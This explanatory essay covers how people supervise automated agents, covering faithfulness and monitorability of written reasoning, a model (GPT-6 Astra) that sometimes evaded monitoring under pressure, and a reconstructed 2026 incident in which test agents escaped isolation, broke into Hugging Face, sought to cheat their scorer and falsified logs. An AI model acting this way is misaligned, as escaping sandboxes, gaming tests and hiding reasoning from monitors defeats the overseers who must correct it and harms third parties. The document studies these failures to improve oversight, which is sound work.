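None of these experiments compared answers on request with a continuous display using the same supervisors and the same faults. Everett compared optional with automatic explanations, but for students who were matching products to processes. Mercado and colleagues varied the content of a continuous display. In 2022, the National Academies listed the choice between continuous, sequential and on-demand information as a question that needed research, citing earlier work by Sanders and colleagues and by Vered and colleagues.

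The cooling loop is a convenient basis for such an experiment. Trained operators would supervise several simulated loops in three conditions:

- *On request:* the operator can type a question and get the controller's readings, reasoning, actions and next step.
- *Continuous:* the same information stays on the screen.
- *Baseline:* the operator has only the ordinary gauges.

The first two conditions must present the same information, or the experiment could not separate the effect of the information from the effect of how it is delivered. Operators would also need the same controls in every condition, including a way to restore a sensor and cancel the bypass. Otherwise, an operator who understood the fault perfectly might still be scored as a failure.

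The controller should make some mistakes that nobody can see on the gauges, such as discarding the wrong sensor, and others that produce a visible surprise. It should also sometimes do the right thing in a way that looks odd, so that an operator can't score well by canceling everything unusual. The most useful measurements would be these:

| Measurement | Reason for taking it |
|---|---|
| Share of the controller's mistakes corrected before they do harm | This is the supervisor's main job. |
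| Time from mistake to detection, and from detection to correction | A slow start suggests a problem with noticing, and a slow finish a problem with reading or acting. |
| When operators ask questions, and how many they ask | Operators can't benefit from answers they never request. |
| Correct actions that operators cancel | A display might make people interfere too much. |
| Faults missed in the other loops | Attention to one loop has a cost elsewhere. |
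| Operators' predictions of the controller's next step, at random pauses | Someone may follow the controller well without happening to meet a fault. |

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose operators correct 40% of the mistakes with answers on request and 60% with a continuous display. An experimenter would need about 95 mistakes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. Twenty-four operators who each met four mistakes per condition would provide 96, but this is only a rough guide because results from the same person tend to resemble each other. Each operator would also need different mistakes in each condition, because anyone who has caught the sensor rule once will look for it again, and the two sets would have to be equally difficult.

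Mistakes should also be rare, because operators who expect trouble ask more questions, which would favor the explanation facility. Rare mistakes make the experiment longer, however. If the controller were wrong in three runs out of eight, as Mercado's agent was, an operator would see four mistakes in about 11 runs. At one mistake in 20 runs, seeing four would take 80 runs. With three-minute runs, that is four hours for each condition and twelve hours for each operator.

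The pattern of results would matter more than which condition performed best overall. If operators with the explanation facility caught mistakes that showed on the gauges but missed those that didn't, a designer could leave most reasoning available on request and permanently display only the steps that the gauges don't reveal, such as discarding a sensor. If operators asked for an explanation in time but were still reading it when the bypass opened, shorter explanations might be enough. If the continuous display improved supervision of one loop but operators missed more faults in the others, the designer would have to decide which loops to give the display space.

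## Written reasoning in language-model agents

Suppose an agent built on a language model took over the cooling loop. A *language model* is a program that produces text one piece at a time, after training on a large amount of human writing. An *agent* connects such a model to tools, so that some of its text works as commands, such as to open a valve or edit a file. Many agents use *reasoning models*, which developers train to write at length before acting or answering. At 20 seconds, this agent might write that the sensors read 42 and 36, that the normal flow is 35, and that sensor 1 must therefore be wrong. It would then issue the command to discard sensor 1.

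This text appears before the command, without anyone typing HOW. An operator reading along could have noticed that the figure of 35 was outdated ninety seconds before the pumps switched. The agent therefore seems to overcome two of the main limits of explanation facilities, if what it writes is a reliable guide to what it does.

### Three records of one decision

The agent can supply three records of its decision about the sensor:

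- *Explanation on request:* the operator asks why it discarded sensor 1, and the model writes an answer.
- *Written reasoning:* the text the model produced while working towards the command, also called its chain of thought.
- *Action log:* the commands the agent issued and the results that came back.

Two tests show how these compare with MYCIN's rule trace:

| Record | Did it take part in producing the result? | Is it available before the action? |
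|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's rule trace | Yes, in that it lists the rules and facts the inference engine used | Yes, for the rule about to run |
| Explanation on request | No, the model composes it separately | Only if somebody asks in time and the agent waits |
| Written reasoning | Partly | Yes, though perhaps only by seconds |
| Action log | Earlier results can affect later actions, but the log omits the reasons | Only if the system holds each command for approval |

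When someone asks an agent for an explanation, the model generates it in a new run. The model can usually reread what it wrote earlier, so the explanation may well be right, but the procedure does not guarantee it. This is much like Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanation, but without the separate store of expert knowledge they wanted to draw on.

The action log would show that the agent discarded sensor 1, but not the figure of 35 that explains the mistake. Written reasoning is harder to classify because the model uses the text but may also use information that isn't in it.

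### Text as working memory

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model sometimes has to write its reasoning down. They include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations. Nearly all leading models use the *Transformer* architecture, which produces each *token* (a word or part of a word) by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't travel back down the stack, so a result that emerges near the top can return to the bottom only as a token, which the model reads when it produces the next one.

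As a simplified example, suppose a model has 60 layers and each can carry out one step of reasoning. A problem needs 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single pass covers at most 60 steps, so the model needs at least four passes and must write intermediate results into the text at least three times.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that sufficiently difficult tasks force a Transformer to use the text it writes as working memory, and that people can understand this text by default. The need for working memory follows from the architecture. The text's readability depends on usage that models learn from human writing, and a model could in principle give words private meanings.

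They also distinguish this *necessity* to write reasoning down from a *propensity* to do so. Choosing between two sensors takes a few comparisons, which the model could probably make in one pass. The cooling agent wrote them out from habit, so it could have made the same choice without the text, or for a reason other than the one it wrote.

Even text that the model needs may be a poor explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Levy and colleagues' argument that written reasoning is better understood as "externalized computational state" than as communication. On that view, it resembles sums jotted in a margin, and a reader has to work out what each one was for.

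### How the cause can go missing

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls written reasoning *faithful* to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithful reasoning as a path, P → C → A, in which the prompt P (everything the model receives) affects the answer A through the written reasoning C. But a model may also have a shortcut, P → A. The written reasoning can then look sensible, and even be correct, without having produced the answer.

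If the cooling agent's prompt includes a note from the last shift that sensor 1 "has been acting up", the note may make the model more likely to discard sensor 1, even if its written reasoning mentions only the readings and the normal flow. An operator who corrected 35 to 42 would expect the agent to keep sensor 1, but the agent might still discard it. MYCIN's diagnoses had no such hidden influence, but its choice of drugs did, in LISP code that left no record.

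Researchers can't easily read a model's internal mechanisms, so they mostly look for telltale behavior:

| Test | What the researchers do | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite questions | Ask whether pump A is older than pump B, then separately whether B is older than A | The model answers "yes" both times, with a different argument each time |
| Hint | Add a suggested answer to the prompt | The answer changes to match the hint, but the text never mentions it |
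| Damaged reasoning | Cut the text short or insert a mistake | The answer stays the same |

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to reasoning models. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that they found the models rarely mentioned hints that had influenced them. Only answers that the hint influenced count toward the rate of mention. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the hint changes 120 answers and the text mentions it in 36 of those cases, so the rate is 30%. The other 880 answers don't count because the hint may have had no effect on them.

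Reasoning models seem to be more faithful than models without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models did substantially better than their ordinary counterparts, though the comparison used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found that reasoning models were more faithful, but not completely so.

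Exam questions may overstate the problem for difficult work, because a model can often answer them without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that the usual tests don't separate a model's need to reason in writing from its tendency to do so. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a finding by Emmons and colleagues that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This is only partly reassuring for a supervisor, because an easy step can still do harm, as when the cooling agent discards the wrong sensor, which is one of the easiest things it does.

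In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. They found that probes applied before the model had written anything predicted this as well as another language model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better. On these questions, then, much of what a reader could learn from the text was already detectable before the text existed.

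In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words at each layer, for each token of its reasoning. They then train a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful, and report that the method carries over to other datasets and models. Such a record would be closer to MYCIN's trace than written reasoning is, because it comes from the computation itself, but it is still an interpretation. An engineer could check MYCIN's English version of Rule 037 against the rule's code, but a language model has no such code to check the descriptions against.

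### A second model as the reader

Supervisors can use written reasoning for *monitoring* as well as explanation. Korbak and colleagues propose having an automated system read an agent's text and flag anything suspicious. The system can then block the agent's action, substitute a safer one or pass the case to a person for review. The system is often another language model, which can read for as long as the agent writes.

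Text can be useful for monitoring even if it is too incomplete to explain a decision. An operator who wants to know why the agent discarded sensor 1 needs the text to mention the shift note, but a monitor looking for misconduct may need only one revealing sentence. Korbak and colleagues report that agents exploiting flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack", and that monitors could catch misbehavior more effectively by reading the reasoning than by reading only the actions.

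*Monitorability* is a different property from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if they omit key factors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive measures of two parts of monitorability, *legibility* (roughly, whether a reader can follow the text) and *coverage* (whether the text includes the reasoning that the output required).

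A monitor looking for deception would have trouble catching the cooling agent's mistake. The agent is trying to do its job, so nothing it writes looks suspicious. The monitor would pass over "the normal flow is 35" unless somebody had told it about the new pumps. Monitors are likely to be better at catching misconduct than honest mistakes, and much of a plant operator's work concerns honest mistakes.

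### A model that is harder to monitor

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that models' written reasoning might not remain useful for monitoring. Training that rewards only correct results may make that reasoning less readable, while rewarding reasoning that looks good may make it a less accurate reflection of the model's decisions. New architectures could also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

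OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes did. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Astra's system card (the developer's technical account of a model) as finding significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths".

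OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned with its developers' intentions than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's definition of monitorability as how much incriminating information about its misbehavior a model's reasoning contains. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehavior that was harder to see. The drop is better evidence of an improvement if the flags depended mainly on actions.

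The company responded by monitoring all external use of Astra where the model has access to tools. It also concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, which seems right given its results.

Astra's architecture added to the concern. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used *looped Transformers*, which send information through the same layers several times before producing a token. In the earlier example, a model that looped four times through its 60 layers could take 240 steps in one pass, so it would no longer have to write anything down to solve the 200-step problem. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard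 for monitorability.

### Reading 1,200 agents after the event

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Many of them got around these restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what they did. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

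The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, and three-quarters of a word per token, the transcripts would total nearly a billion words. One person reading 200 words a minute would need about 40 working years to finish them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure. Another described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change with an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR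 could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading.

The written reasoning still revealed a mistaken belief that an investigator could only have guessed at from the action log. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the answers that would have passed their tests, yet they kept looking for ways to cheat because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have submitted the answers.

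The agents' motives for attacking Hugging Face were less clear, and two sets of investigators gave somewhat different accounts of them even though both had the agents' reasoning. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts, but the investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts more weight on their search for solutions.

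The action logs needed checking too. METR estimates that agents falsified some logged commands in about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

### What reading could have done at the time

OpenAI's timeline shows when people had an opportunity to intervene:

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
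|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects suspicious network activity. Responders trace it to the cybersecurity test and an improvised message board. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shut it down. |
| July 7 | Testing resumes. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board. |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server. |
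| July 11, 16:07 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's machines. |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity, which it links to the attack the next day. |

The June alert came two weeks before the breach. Responders connected it to the right test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board's significance. More information might not have helped unless someone had also understood it and stopped the agents.

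The agents' reasoning could have made the danger more obvious. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", referring to Hugging Face's systems. A monitor could flag that sentence without understanding the whole attack. At the time, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly in internal coding work, not in research tests like this one.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the claim rests on the company's word. OpenAI also revised the system after the incident, so it should detect that attack more easily than a new one.

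There would have been time to act on an alert. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the people it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Together, these steps would take an hour, and eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak from Hugging Face and the first command on its machines. This procedure would be too slow for the cooling operator, with a bypass due to open in 50 seconds, so an automatic check would have to stop the command before it ran.

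A monitor reading one transcript at a time would not have produced METR's account, because seeing the scale of the cooperation requires comparing many transcripts. METR also found that messages and pieces of reasoning were hard to interpret out of context. But a responder could have paused the test without knowing which agents were coordinating the others.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is much more skeptical, arguing that monitoring written reasoning offers little practical protection because detecting misbehavior in one agent's record is very different from running an alert system across millions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company runs a million agents a day, of which 100 do something harmful. Its monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless agent in 1,000. Staff would receive about 1,090 alerts a day, only 8% of them real. Reviewing them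 at ten minutes each would take 182 hours, or about 23 eight-hour shifts.

The monitor can still be useful. Korbak and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms are tolerable when the system can easily have the model try again. A person then needs to see only the cases that remain suspicious or where an interruption would cause serious problems. Küsters's objection is weaker for a monitor that can pause or retry by itself than for one that sends every alert to a person.

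On the optimistic view, written reasoning improves on MYCIN's explanations because it gives supervisors an account in ordinary language before the action, without their having to ask, and an automated monitor can read it without tiring. This view has good support in cases where agents write openly about breaking a rule. On the opposing view, supervisors face the same problems they had with expert systems, with far more text and a weaker link between the text and the decision. The opposing view fits the cooling agent better, because the error is a plausible sentence that neither a busy operator nor a monitor looking for misconduct has reason to question.

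### Plans, pauses and approvals

Designers have also looked for ways to let people supervise an agent without reading all its reasoning. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype for agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The user and the agent work through a task like this:

1. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then proposes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language.
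2. The user edits the steps, or asks for changes, and accepts the plan.
3. The agent carries it out while the interface shows its progress and a live view of its browser.
4. The user can pause the agent, give it new instructions or take over the browser and then hand control back.
5. The agent asks for approval before certain actions, such as a payment.
6. At the end, the user can inspect what it did at each step or ask follow-up questions.

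The plan does better than written reasoning on both tests. The user can see it before the agent acts, and it helps produce the result because the agent works from the same list of steps. Editing the list should therefore change what the agent does. The pause and takeover functions also give the user much more directability than the cooling operator's single switch.

Mozannar and colleagues tried the prototype with 12 people who had some experience with AI agents. In an hour-long session, each supervised three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing the price of aquarium passes with daily tickets. Seven participants edited plans before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. Four thought the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't incorporated their changes.

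Several of the difficulties with expert systems' explanations reappeared. Three participants found the agent's reasoning text too long, and participants generally preferred to check its work using screenshots and other visual evidence. Only two used the chat to ask the agent to verify something. Two had trouble working out what the agent had done when they returned to a task, and two suggested a summary of where each task stood, which NASA's engineers had also needed. Four wanted to correct a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there.

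Participants wanted to approve payments, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Some also noticed errors but let them pass. One saw in the interface that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website. This participant could have used the interface to intervene, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The study had no comparison group and the tasks were low-risk, so it shows how people used the controls but not whether the controls made them better supervisors. A larger experiment replaced the person with a second language model that had extra information about each task. Over 162 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of them. Some of the gain may have come from the second model doing the work, because it supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks when the agent had none. A language model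 is also unlikely to ignore a request because it is busy with something else.

In 2026, OpenAI recommended that customers let another model handle some approvals. Codex, its coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode that checks commands needing special permission before they run, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. In preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Auto-review spares people many routine requests, but it then asks them only about commands that the reviewing model flags as risky.
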